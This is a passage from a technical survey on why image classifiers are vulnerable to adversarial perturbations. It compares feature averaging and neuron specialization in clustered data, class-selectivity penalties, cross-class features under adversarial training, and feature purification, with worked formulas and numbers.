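For clustered data, Frei and colleagues show that every stationary point classifies new inputs accurately but fails under an attack whose length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$. A single attack direction, the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, works for almost all inputs and for every such network of any width. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, had proved a narrower version that covered only attacks on the training inputs. It also required those inputs to be nearly perpendicular to each other, which limited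 it to training sets with fewer inputs than each input has dimensions.

A short calculation suggests why small weights favour averaging. Suppose there are no biases and the output has to be 1 at each of the five positive centres. A neuron with incoming weights $\mathbf{w}$ and outgoing weight $v$ adds $\frac{1}{2}(v^2 + \|\mathbf{w}\|^2)$, which is at least $v\|\mathbf{w}\|$, to the quantity that training minimizes. One averaging neuron adds at least $\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{d}$. Five specialized neurons add at least $1/\sqrt{d}$ each, or $5/\sqrt{d}$ in total, which is more than twice as much for the same outputs. This is only a rough guide, because a stationary point need not be the minimum. Weight decay penalizes the same sum of squares, so it may encourage averaging even though it removes frozen starting weights.

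Frei and colleagues did not determine what the individual neurons learn. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that with small starting weights, the trained network approaches the feature-averaging network. Li, Pan and colleagues proved this for networks in which the outgoing weights stay fixed at $1/m$ for $m$ neurons and $-1/m$ for another $m$. In their Theorem 4.5, the incoming weights of every neuron $r$ on side $s$ (positive or negative) satisfy

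$$\mathbf{w}_{s,r} \approx \lambda \sum_{j \in J_s} \frac{\boldsymbol\mu_j}{\|\boldsymbol\mu_j\|^2}$$

after enough training steps, with the same factor $\lambda$ for all neurons.

The proof tracks the weights through each gradient step, which adds to a neuron's weights a multiple of every training input on which the neuron is active. The starting weights are so small that after the first step, every positive neuron is active on every positive training input. From then on, the ReLU no longer separates the clusters within a class. The loss is steeper for inputs on which the network is less confident, so these inputs contribute more to the next step until the network's confidence on them catches up. All clusters of a class therefore contribute almost equally. Their shared coefficient grows roughly as $\log(\eta t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the number of steps, while the coefficients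 of the opposite class stay near zero.

This result applies after a finite number of steps, whereas Frei and colleagues describe a limit that training approaches very slowly. However, both theorems require far more dimensions than our example has. Li, Pan and colleagues assume that $d$ is at least on the order of $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters. The explicit condition in Frei and colleagues' theorem would require about 51 million. The attack in the proof of Theorem 4.5 is also long, at $4\sqrt{d/k}$ when the classes are equal. With ten clusters its length is 70, and an attack of length 39.2 already defeats any classifier. The theorem can therefore show that a network is less robust than the best possible one only when there are more than 32 clusters.

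Simulations suggest that averaging is much more common than these conditions imply. Li, Pan and colleagues trained a network with ten neurons on 1,000 inputs from our example, and its neurons learned averages. The same happened with 50,000 inputs, with centres half or twice as long relative to the noise, and with centres of unequal length. Averaging depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights. They also tried centres that were not quite perpendicular, but the largest cosine between two centres was 0.009, about half what is typical for random vectors with 3,072 values. This test therefore reveals little about clusters that overlap substantially, such as cats and dogs.

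### An activation function that favours single clusters

Min and Vidal proposed to prevent averaging by changing the activation function. Their polynomial ReLU gives a neuron with weights $\mathbf{w}$ the activation

$$\frac{\max(0,\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x})^p}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary ReLU without a bias. For any $p$ and an input of length 1, the activation equals the ordinary one multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the weights. With $p = 3$, a neuron that averages five clusters (cosine 0.447 with each centre) keeps a fifth of its ordinary activation at each centre, while a neuron aligned with one centre keeps its full activation there.

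The exponent $p$ affects which direction a neuron learns. With small starting weights, neurons first turn and only later grow. If the training inputs are exactly the cluster centres, each centre on which a neuron is active pulls the neuron's direction with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$. Suppose a positive neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with two positive centres, a ratio of 1.2. With $p = 1$, both centres pull equally and the neuron drifts towards their average. With $p = 2$, the pulls have the same ratio as the cosines, so that ratio stays at 1.2. With $p = 3$, the pulls are 0.36 and 0.25, a ratio of 1.44, so the neuron turns towards the first centre and the ratio of its cosines grows. Neurons therefore specialize in this way only if the exponent is above 2.

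In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that training with $p \ge 3$ produces one group of neurons per cluster. In 2025 they proved this for every $p > 2$, assuming little noise, a squared-error loss and small initial weights with a particular balance between the layers. The resulting network is almost as robust as any classifier can be, without adversarial training.

Their simulations were consistent with this. With ten clusters, 1,000 input values and 2,000 neurons, ordinary ReLU neurons learned the two class averages. With $p = 3$, the neurons learned all ten centres, and the network was much more robust. On data with 20 clusters, Min and Vidal also tried a deeper ReLU network, a network with an S-shaped activation function and a linear classifier. All three were much less robust than the network with $p = 3$.

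The exponent also matters after training, even if every neuron is perfectly aligned with one centre. Suppose an attacker starts at a positive centre, removes part of it and adds equal parts of $m$ negative centres. If the network has one neuron per cluster and no biases, the smallest change that brings the output to zero has length

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1 + m^{2/p - 1}}}.$$

With $p = 1$, spreading the attack over all five negative centres reduces the required length from 39.2 to 22.6, because the output adds up five weakly activated neurons. With $p = 2$, the number of targets makes no difference. With $p = 3$, spreading makes the attack less efficient, so the attacker does best with a single target, which requires a length of 39.2.

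A network whose best-alignment curve is flat at 1 can therefore still become easier to fool as the number of clusters grows. To be robust, it must also suppress weak activations. The feature-decoupling network does this with its threshold of $d/2$, and the polynomial network does it with its exponent.

Min and Vidal's results on real images further weaken the link with specialization. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST as odd or even, so that each digit could act as a cluster. Robust accuracy rose with the exponent $p$, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal suggest that robustness rose because a higher exponent keeps the hidden activations more varied. Networks with a higher exponent were also more robust when the task was to identify the digit itself, where the classes have no given subclasses.

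### Training with cluster labels

Li, Pan and colleagues kept the ordinary ReLU but changed the labels, training a network with $k$ outputs to identify each input's cluster. A softmax function converts the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The network classifies an input as positive if the positive clusters have the higher combined probability. Their Theorem 4.7 shows that gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. Exponentiation makes the largest output dominate, so the softmax takes the place of the threshold.

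The proof guarantees robustness against changes of up to $\sqrt{d}/10$, which is 5.5 in our example. That is less than the 17.5 that fools the averaging network, although the actual radius of a network with perfectly aligned neurons would be close to 39.2. The proven radius exceeds $\sqrt{d/k}$ only if there are more than 100 clusters.

Cluster labels alone do not rule out a fragile network. Proposition 4.8 describes one that names every cluster correctly, with almost no loss, using one neuron per cluster. The weights of neuron $j$ are its own centre plus the sum of all centres in its class:

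$$\mathbf{w}_j = \boldsymbol\mu_j + \sum_{l \in J_s} \boldsymbol\mu_l.$$

In each neuron's weights, its own cluster's centre counts twice and the other centres in its class count once. On an input from cluster 1, neuron 1 has an activation of about $2d$ and the other four positive neurons have about $d$, so the network identifies the right cluster. In our example, each neuron has a cosine of 0.707 with its own centre and 0.354 with the other four in its class. An attacker can still exploit the shared part of the weights by reducing the input's components along all positive centres and increasing those along all negative ones. The smallest successful change is $2\sqrt{d/(k+6)}$, which is 27.7 for ten clusters.

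The table compares the four networks for inputs at the cluster centres, with equal classes and $d$ = 3,072. Alignment is the height of the flat best-alignment curve, and length is the size of the smallest change that brings an input to the point where the answer flips.

| Network | Alignment, 10 clusters | Length, 10 clusters | Alignment, 100 clusters | Length, 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
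| Feature averaging | 0.447 | 17.5 | 0.141 | 5.5 |
| Own centre counted twice, softmax | 0.707 | 27.7 | 0.275 | 10.8 |
| One neuron per cluster, no threshold | 1 | 22.6 | 1 | 7.8 |
| One neuron per cluster, threshold | 1 | 39.2 | 1 | 39.2 |

Proposition 4.8 shows that checking only which cluster each neuron matches best can be misleading, since its network is perfectly specialized by that test. The height of the network's curve gives a better indication, because 0.707 is below the 0.8 under which Yang and colleagues call a neuron unspecialized. The curve is less informative for the network without a threshold. That network has perfect alignment but is less robust than the one from Proposition 4.8, because robustness also depends on how the later layers combine the neurons.

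Adversarial training can produce specialized neurons without cluster labels. Li, Pan and colleagues attacked the training inputs of the two-class task with changes of length 40, the size that gave the most robust network of those they tried. Its neurons tended towards single clusters, but less clearly than those of the network trained on cluster labels, and it was slightly less robust. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that adversarial training raised their students' curves. In the cluster setting, one reason for the specialization is that an averaging network would fail on the attacked training inputs.

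### Two labels or ten on real images

Li, Pan and colleagues tested the same idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its first five classes (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer) into one class and the other five into another. They compared training on these two labels with training on the original ten.

One experiment on individual neurons used a network already trained on CIFAR-10, with its final layer replaced by a small ReLU network of 30 neurons. Only the last two layers were trained, and the average activations for each original class served as the cluster centres. When the ten classes were grouped into two labels of five, the neurons for each label had nearly equal cosines with all five of its centres. With ten separate labels, each neuron aligned mostly with one centre.

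The earlier layers had probably learned to separate the ten classes, so this experiment shows only that the final layers can merge clusters present in their input. Li, Pan and colleagues found the same pattern with image representations from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP had not been trained on the CIFAR-10 labels, but its representations of CIFAR-10 images formed approximate clusters by class.

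To measure robustness, they trained complete 18-layer networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, where the two labels were odd and even. They tested all networks on the two-class task with PGD attacks of increasing size. On both data sets, the networks trained on ten labels kept higher robust accuracy than those trained on two as the attacks grew, under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits.

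Specialization may not explain this, for two reasons. First, the alignment results come from small networks on top of a finished one, while the robustness results come from networks trained from scratch, so the results do not show that the more robust networks had more specialized neurons. Second, ten labels contain more information than two, which could improve robustness in other ways. There was a similar difference between logits and labels for Yang and colleagues' students.

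Third, Li, Pan and colleagues got a two-class answer from ten outputs by adding the five positive outputs and subtracting the five negative ones, instead of using the theorem's softmax rule. For perfectly aligned neurons without biases, this gives the table's network without a threshold. With ten clusters, that network is only 1.3 times as robust as feature averaging. The softmax rule might have produced a larger advantage.

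More detailed labels are also far from a complete defence, because ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers learn from all ten labels and are still easy to fool. If averaging is the cause, it must involve features finer than the ten classes. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that networks combine many small, meaningful features into one fragile feature, and cite earlier work in which labelling the parts of objects made classifiers more robust.

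### When neurons specialize without cluster labels

Two studies from 2026 found that ordinary training can produce specialized neurons even when the labels do not identify the clusters. *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) trained networks of 1,000 ReLU neurons on two classes made up of 30 clusters. Each cluster centre was a pattern with 5 active entries out of 500, and each entry had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4.

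As training went on, clusters that already activated an influential neuron strongly came to activate it more, and weaker clusters of the same class came to activate it less. Peiffer and colleagues attribute this to difficult inputs, whose noise makes them resemble the other class. Once the network classifies the easy inputs correctly, the difficult ones dominate the loss and push the neuron's activations down. Clusters that activate the neuron strongly continue to activate it, but the pre-activations of weaker clusters fall below zero, where the ReLU stops those clusters from contributing to the gradient. The random starting weights determine which clusters activate a neuron most strongly by the end of training.

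This happened only with several hidden neurons, a nonlinear activation function and enough noise in the training data. If any of these was missing, the neurons separated the two classes without distinguishing clusters, and accuracy was about 80%.

This seems to conflict with the proof that two-class training leads to averaging, but noise can explain the difference. With equally long, perpendicular centres and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction, the output of an averaging classifier lies about

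$$R = \frac{\|\boldsymbol\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt{k}}$$

standard deviations from the point where it would make a mistake. In our example $R$ is 17.5, so averaging is accurate and training has little reason to do anything else. Even when Li, Pan and colleagues halved the length of the centres, $R$ was still 8.8. In Peiffer and colleagues' data, $R$ is only about 1.0 if we ignore overlaps between the patterns. An averaging classifier would then be right on about 85% of inputs, which is close to the accuracy they found without specialization. To do better, the network has to distinguish the clusters.

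The same formula limits how much averaging can explain. The attack on an averaging network has length $R\sigma$, so the network is accurate but easy to fool only if this length is several times the noise in one direction and still small compared with the input. In our example, the attack has length 17.5, which is 22% of the length of a typical input, while the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 is less than 2% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image. An averaging network would need about 1,800 clusters to be that fragile, and with $\sigma = 1$ it would then classify only about 90% of ordinary inputs correctly. It could be both that fragile and highly accurate only if the noise were smaller.

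If noise encourages specialization, moderate noise during training might make a network more robust. Peiffer and colleagues found that networks trained with moderate noise were more accurate across a range of noise levels, while networks trained with strong noise memorized the training inputs. However, they tested only random noise, which does much less damage than an attack of the same length. The noise in their data has a length of about 8.9, but it typically affects an averaging classifier as much as an attack of length 0.4.

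Specialization can also arise because the clusters require different computations. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to predict a number instead of a class. The inputs came from 25 clusters, and in each cluster the correct number depended on a different direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ of the input. A neuron that averaged several clusters would mix the direction that matters in each cluster with directions that are irrelevant there.

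They measure how much of a neuron's weight vector lies in the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and its predictive direction, both of length 1:

$$S_j = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \boldsymbol\mu_c)^2 + (\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_c)^2}}{\|\mathbf{w}_j\|}.$$

A neuron counts as specialized if its score is at least 0.9. Among the ReLU neurons that mattered for the output, 15.7% were specialized, compared with almost none after the directions of their weights were randomized. With GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, the share was 77.7%. But the ReLU network had more specialized neurons in total, about 609 compared with 335, because it used about 3,879 of its 4,096 neurons and the GELU network used only 431.

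Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of this task, neurons specialize early in training if the starting weights are small enough. Small starting weights led to averaging in the two-class task of Li, Pan and colleagues, so the effect of small weights depends on what the network has to learn.

The study is about how much training data a network needs, and its main experiments measure prediction error on unmodified inputs, so they provide no evidence about adversarial robustness. The score would also be an incomplete predictor of robustness, because a neuron whose weights point only along $\mathbf{v}_c$ has a perfect score of 1 but is equally active on inputs from all 25 clusters. An attacker could use such neurons on inputs from any cluster, much as in the network without a threshold. Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore report a second measure, the share of a neuron's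 squared activation that comes from its own cluster. About a third of the specialized ReLU neurons received half or less of their squared activation from their own cluster.

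## Raising and lowering class selectivity on purpose

In the experiments so far, networks became more or less specialized because of their data, labels or training method, any of which could also have affected robustness directly. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed one kind of specialization, class selectivity, while leaving the data and labels alone, by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalizes selectivity. That study measured accuracy on unmodified images. They then used the same method to study robustness in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020, revised 2021). Higher selectivity made networks harder to fool with adversarial examples but worse at recognizing images with ordinary defects such as blur.

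### Scoring a neuron by its preferred class

To score a convolutional neuron, we average its activations over all positions of an image, then over all test images of each class. This gives one number per class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest of these numbers and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average of the others, the class selectivity index is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}} + 10^{-7}}.$$

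The tiny constant prevents division by zero when a neuron never activates. Such a "dead" neuron scores 0.

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.9 on trucks and 0.3 on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Its class selectivity index is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. An index of 0.5 always means the neuron responds three times as strongly to its preferred class as to the rest. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

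The index measures something different from best correlation, which compares a student neuron with a teacher neuron. If a feature occurs equally in $m$ of $C$ classes and never in the others, a neuron that detects it perfectly has an index of

$$\frac{C-m}{C+m-2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, a detector for wheels, which automobiles and trucks share, would have a class selectivity score of 0.8. A detector for a feature shared by five classes would score 0.38, and one for a feature common to all ten would score 0. All three neurons could be exact copies of teacher neurons. The score also depends on the number of classes. A detector for a feature shared by 20 of 200 classes would still score 0.83.

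A high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron responds to only one feature, either. A neuron that detects both cat ears and truck cabs could score 0.8, the same as the wheel detector. The index also barely distinguishes the two solutions for clustered data. In the example with ten clusters, neurons score about 0.97 in the feature-averaging network and 1 in the feature-decoupling network, although the second network withstands input changes more than twice as large.

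### A penalty on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos train with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's predicted probability for class $c$. The second contains the mean selectivity index $\mu_{SI}$, averaged first within each layer and then across layers so that deeper layers, which have more neurons, don't dominate. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalizes it. With $\alpha = -1$, for example, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the total loss as long as the classification loss rises by less than 0.13. The mean leaves out the output layer because its neurons have to be selective.

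Researchers had previously studied selectivity mostly by ablation, switching off neurons in a trained network. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that switching off the most selective neurons of a trained ResNet-50 reduced accuracy less than switching off random ones. But ablation only shows how much a trained network depends on the removed neurons, which other neurons may duplicate. It can't show whether the network would have done as well if it had never learned those neurons.

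Leavitt and Morcos used the penalty to show that image classifiers need very little class selectivity. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Without the penalty, the network had a mean selectivity index of 0.35 and classified 51.57% of test images correctly. With $\alpha = -1$, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With $\alpha = -3$, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, had a mean index of 0.22 without the penalty, and the researchers could reduce this by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2% in accuracy.

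Raising selectivity reduced accuracy much more than lowering it did. Even the smallest reward tested lowered ResNet18's accuracy significantly, and with $\alpha = 5$ it fell to about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty without becoming less selective as a whole. Suppose one neuron responds to cats with strength 2 and to dogs with strength 1, and another does the reverse. Neither is very selective, but twice the first activation minus the second responds only to cats. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. So the penalty mostly removes selectivity instead of spreading it over several neurons.

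This check rules out a trivial explanation, but it makes the robustness results harder to attribute to single neurons, because the penalty changes what a whole layer represents. If the penalty had only redistributed the same information among neurons, and later layers had adjusted to match, the network's outputs and robustness would have stayed the same.

### Opposite effects on attacks and corruptions

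For the robustness study, Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, with 5 to 20 random seeds per setting. Differences between settings are therefore unlikely to be due to chance differences in starting weights. The repeated runs are a considerable improvement on the comparisons by Yang and colleagues, which often used a single student for each training method.

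Networks with higher selectivity were more accurate under both FGSM and PGD. One sentence in the paper's results section states the reverse, but the figures and the abstract both show that selectivity helps against these attacks. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) summarizes the finding the same way.

Lowering selectivity had the opposite effect on robustness to corruptions, which are changes such as noise, blur, fog and compression that nobody has chosen to fool the network. It raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%. Better accuracy in general can explain only part of this 3.5-point gain, because the penalty never improved ResNet18's accuracy on unmodified images by more than about 2 points in the first study. In relative terms, accuracy rose by about a quarter on corrupted images and by at most 4% on unmodified ones.

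The two results mean that the relationship between class selectivity and robustness depends on the kind of robustness. A lower mean index would predict better performance on a foggy photograph but worse performance against an attacker. Using this penalty to improve one kind of robustness reduces the other.

Selectivity had no effect on a third kind of difficult input, natural adversarial examples, which are unmodified photographs that researchers collected because trained classifiers get them wrong. These photographs are hard for many networks, whereas a gradient-based attack exploits the weaknesses of one particular network, so there is little reason to expect the same defence to work on both.

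Leavitt and Morcos also found that adversarial training with PGD raised class selectivity, even though the loss did not reward it. Yang and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training raised their students' sorted best-correlation curves, although the two measures can disagree about a given neuron. Dead neurons complicate such comparisons because they score 0. A training method that changes the number of dead neurons therefore also changes the mean index, even if all other neurons respond as before.

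### How strong were the attacks?

The PGD results come from attacks with an unusually small step size of 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker needs 314 such steps to reach the usual limit of 8/255, and 628 to reach 16/255. An attack with fewer steps can't reach the limit, so the limit overstates the size of the attack. For the analysis of dimensionality, Leavitt and Morcos used 40 steps, which can change a pixel by at most 0.004, or about 1/255. They don't state in the text how many steps they used for the accuracy results, so we can't assume that those results cover the attack sizes researchers usually use to compare defences.

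FGSM avoids this problem because it takes a single full-sized step, but it is usually the weaker attack. Agreement between the two attacks is useful because they have different weaknesses, but both depend on the network's gradients.

Gradient masking is a concern, particularly for highly selective networks, because a neuron that outputs zero for most classes passes no gradient for those inputs. An attack that relies on gradients may then miss a harmful change. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos created adversarial examples using networks trained without the selectivity term and applied them to the others. When the changes were large, highly selective networks were still less vulnerable than networks with low selectivity, which suggests that masking does not fully explain the difference.

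The check is not decisive, because adversarial examples transfer best between similar networks, and the first study found that the penalty makes a network's representations differ from an ordinary network's. A highly selective network might resist adversarial examples made for another network simply because it works differently. An attack that uses only the tested network's outputs would avoid both problems.

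In ResNet20, the relationship between selectivity and adversarial robustness no longer held at high selectivity, possibly because the network had stopped working well in general. In the first study, rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet20's accuracy even more sharply than ResNet18's. Stronger rewards also coincided with more dead neurons, but Leavitt and Morcos ruled those out as the cause of the lost accuracy.

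The loss of ordinary accuracy does not undermine the main result, since a network can't score well under attack by getting the unaltered inputs wrong. A highly selective network scores higher under attack than a less selective one only if the attack removes fewer of its correct answers, by a margin larger than the accuracy it gave up in training. But the loss makes the method unattractive as a defence. The method would have to protect better than adversarial training does for the same loss of accuracy, and the study was not designed to show that.

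### Why selectivity might help only against attackers

Leavitt and Morcos look for an explanation in the gradients. The input-output Jacobian $J$ is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input value:

$$J_{ci} = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}, \qquad f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta) - f(\mathbf{x}) \approx J\boldsymbol\delta.$$

An attacker looks for the direction $\boldsymbol\delta$ in which the outputs change most. The largest singular value of $J$, $s_1$, gives the size of this change for a step of length 1. Random noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so its effect depends on all the singular values, through $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$. Two networks can therefore be equally resistant to noise but not to attack. For example, if one network has a single nonzero singular value of 3 and another has nine singular values of 1, noise affects them equally, but an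 attacker can change the first network's outputs three times as much.

The same gradients, computed for single hidden neurons, vary more from image to image and from neuron to neuron in highly selective networks. Neurons in networks with low selectivity take part more evenly in processing every image, and Leavitt and Morcos conclude that this makes those networks easier to attack.

Sharing work among neurons could help against corruptions at the same time. Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally to an output and a corruption gives each a random error of 0.01. Many of the errors cancel, so their sum is typically about 0.1. An attacker who can push all 100 neurons by 0.01 in the same harmful direction causes a total error of 1.

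One problem with this explanation is that an attacker may not need many neurons. Suri and Evans fooled a standard network on 99.9% of inputs by trying attacks on just 16 neurons, one at a time. Having fewer neurons process each image would help only if those neurons were also hard to manipulate.

The third part of the explanation is dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary across images. Three neurons contribute three dimensions if they vary independently, but only one if they always rise and fall together. Leavitt and Morcos found that the early layers of less selective networks had more dimensions, and that adversarial examples increased the dimensionality of these layers more than corruptions did. In their view, an attacker has more directions in which to push a representation with more dimensions.

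Having more directions does not in itself make a network less robust. In the example of the two Jacobians, the network whose sensitivity is spread over nine directions is the safer one. Dimensionality counts the directions that attacks use across many images, but an attack on a single image needs only one good direction. The measurements also come from the 40-step attacks, which were at most about an eighth of the usual size. The experiment shows that the penalty affects robustness, but not which change is responsible, because the penalty altered selectivity, gradients and dimensionality together. Separating them would take a second intervention, such as changing selectivity while holding dimensionality fixed.

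### Selectivity for patterns and information about classes

Other researchers have reused the selectivity penalty, for example in the 2023 work on early training, but apparently nobody has published a replication of the robustness experiments. The closest later studies use other measures of specialization or other kinds of networks.

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, studied selectivity for a preferred input pattern instead of a class. In a sparse coding network, neurons compete by inhibiting each other, so only a few are active on any input. An ordinary neuron's response before the ReLU depends only on a weighted sum of its inputs, so the inputs that produce the same response form a flat surface. We can move an input far along this surface, making it less and less like the preferred pattern, without changing the response. Inhibition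 from other neurons curves the surface, so an input less like the preferred pattern must be stronger to produce the same response. Paiton and colleagues found that this curvature made neurons more selective and protected against adversarial changes. Their result gives a geometric reason for a link between selectivity and robustness, but the protection depends on inhibition among neurons, which ordinary convolutional networks lack.

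*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) examined spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The neurons whose firing carried the most information about the class changed their responses least under FGSM. This fits the idea that class-related neurons are more stable, but it is a correlation within trained networks. In one late layer, the informative neurons also had many connections, which might average out the attack's effect. Information about classes also differs from class selectivity, because a neuron that responds at a different level to each of ten classes can carry a lot of information and still have a low selectivity index.

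Mistakes in the training labels are another kind of disturbance that isn't designed to fool the network. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) found that classifiers that did well despite wrong labels tended to rely on features that respond to a single class. In one comparison, the most important feature for boathouses, the class with the highest accuracy, responded only to boathouses, while the most important feature for jeans, the class with the lowest accuracy, responded to several classes. Selectivity went with better performance here, unlike in the tests on corrupted images. The findings don't contradict each other, because wrong labels affect what a network learns, while blur affects the images it receives after training.

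### Robust networks that share features between classes

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found that adversarially trained networks relied most on features shared between classes, such as wheels, at the point in training when they were most robust. This is the strongest evidence against a simple link between class selectivity and adversarial robustness.

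Their measure starts from the last hidden layer. For each class $i$, they multiply every neuron's activation by its outgoing weight to the score of class $i$, and average these products over attacked test images of that class. The result is a vector $A_i$ that shows how much each neuron contributes to recognizing the class. They then add up the cosines between the vectors of different classes, counting negative ones as zero:

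$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max\left(0,\ \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}\right).$$

A higher class attribution similarity (CAS) means the network uses more of the same neurons for different classes. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so the maximum CAS is 90.

The table shows CAS and robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of three sizes.

| Point in training | CAS, 8/255 | CAS, 12/255 | CAS, 16/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 12/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
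|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Last epoch | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

For each attack size, both CAS and robust accuracy rise and then fall during training. The late drop in robust accuracy is called robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. Wei and colleagues attribute it to training with labels that name only one class. A wheel detector raises the scores of both automobiles and trucks, but a picture labeled as a truck should get a high score only for trucks. Late in training, the network can lower its loss further by no longer using wheels and instead relying on features that belong to one class.

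They also show mathematically why this is a mistake. In their model, each of three classes has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two. A feature that is present has a normally distributed value with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and an absent one is 0. The network gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to each shared one. An attacker may change every feature by $\varepsilon$, which must be less than $\mu/2$. The probability that the correct class still scores higher than a given wrong one is

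$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this is 84% if the network ignores shared features and 92% if it weights both kinds equally. The shared features provide a second, independent piece of evidence about the class.

The features in this model stay separate. A neuron that detected one shared feature would be perfectly specialized for that feature, but its class selectivity index would be only 1/3. Robustness can therefore benefit from neurons with low class selectivity even when no neuron mixes features.

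Wei and colleagues also report much lower CAS values after standard training than after adversarial training, although they measured these on unmodified images. This result and the finding that PGD training raises class selectivity can both be true, despite the apparent conflict. If a neuron that responded weakly to all ten classes becomes a wheel detector, its selectivity index rises to 0.8, and it now contributes to the scores for both automobiles and trucks. The index also covers hidden layers throughout the network, while CAS covers only the last hidden layer and takes outgoing weights into account.

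CAS is not a reliable predictor of robustness either. For all three attack sizes, the network shares more features between classes at epoch 10 than at the last epoch, but is 4.3 to 5.6 points less robust. Early in training, a network may share features because it has not yet learned to tell similar classes apart.

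## Features that share neurons

In two accounts, adversarial examples arise because neurons mix features, and class selectivity does not show whether a neuron does this. In the feature purification account, training leaves faint traces of many other features in each neuron's weights. In the superposition account, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with each other.

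### Faint mixtures in a neuron's weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, assume that every input combines a few features from a long list, plus noise:

$$\mathbf{x} = M\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol\xi.$$

The columns $\mathbf{M}_1, \dots, \mathbf{M}_d$ of $M$ are perpendicular unit vectors, one for each of $d$ features. The vector $\mathbf{z}$ holds the feature values, only about $k$ of which are nonzero. The label is the sign of $\mathbf{w}^\star \cdot \mathbf{z}$, a weighted sum of the feature values.

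They prove that standard training of a ReLU network with one hidden layer produces many neurons whose weights, apart from their overall scale, are roughly

$$\mathbf{w}_i \approx \mathbf{M}_j + \Theta\Big(\frac{k}{d}\Big) \sum_{j' \ne j} w^\star_{j'} \mathbf{M}_{j'},$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The neuron has learned feature $j$ plus a small amount of every other feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture.

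For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, of which 50 are active with values of 0.141 or −0.141, and the label is the sign of their unweighted sum. On one input this sum is about 1. If the constant hidden by $\Theta$ is 1, each feature in the mixture has a weight of 50/10,000 = 0.005. The mixture then adds about 0.005 to a neuron's weighted sum, compared with 0.141 from the neuron's own feature when that feature is active.

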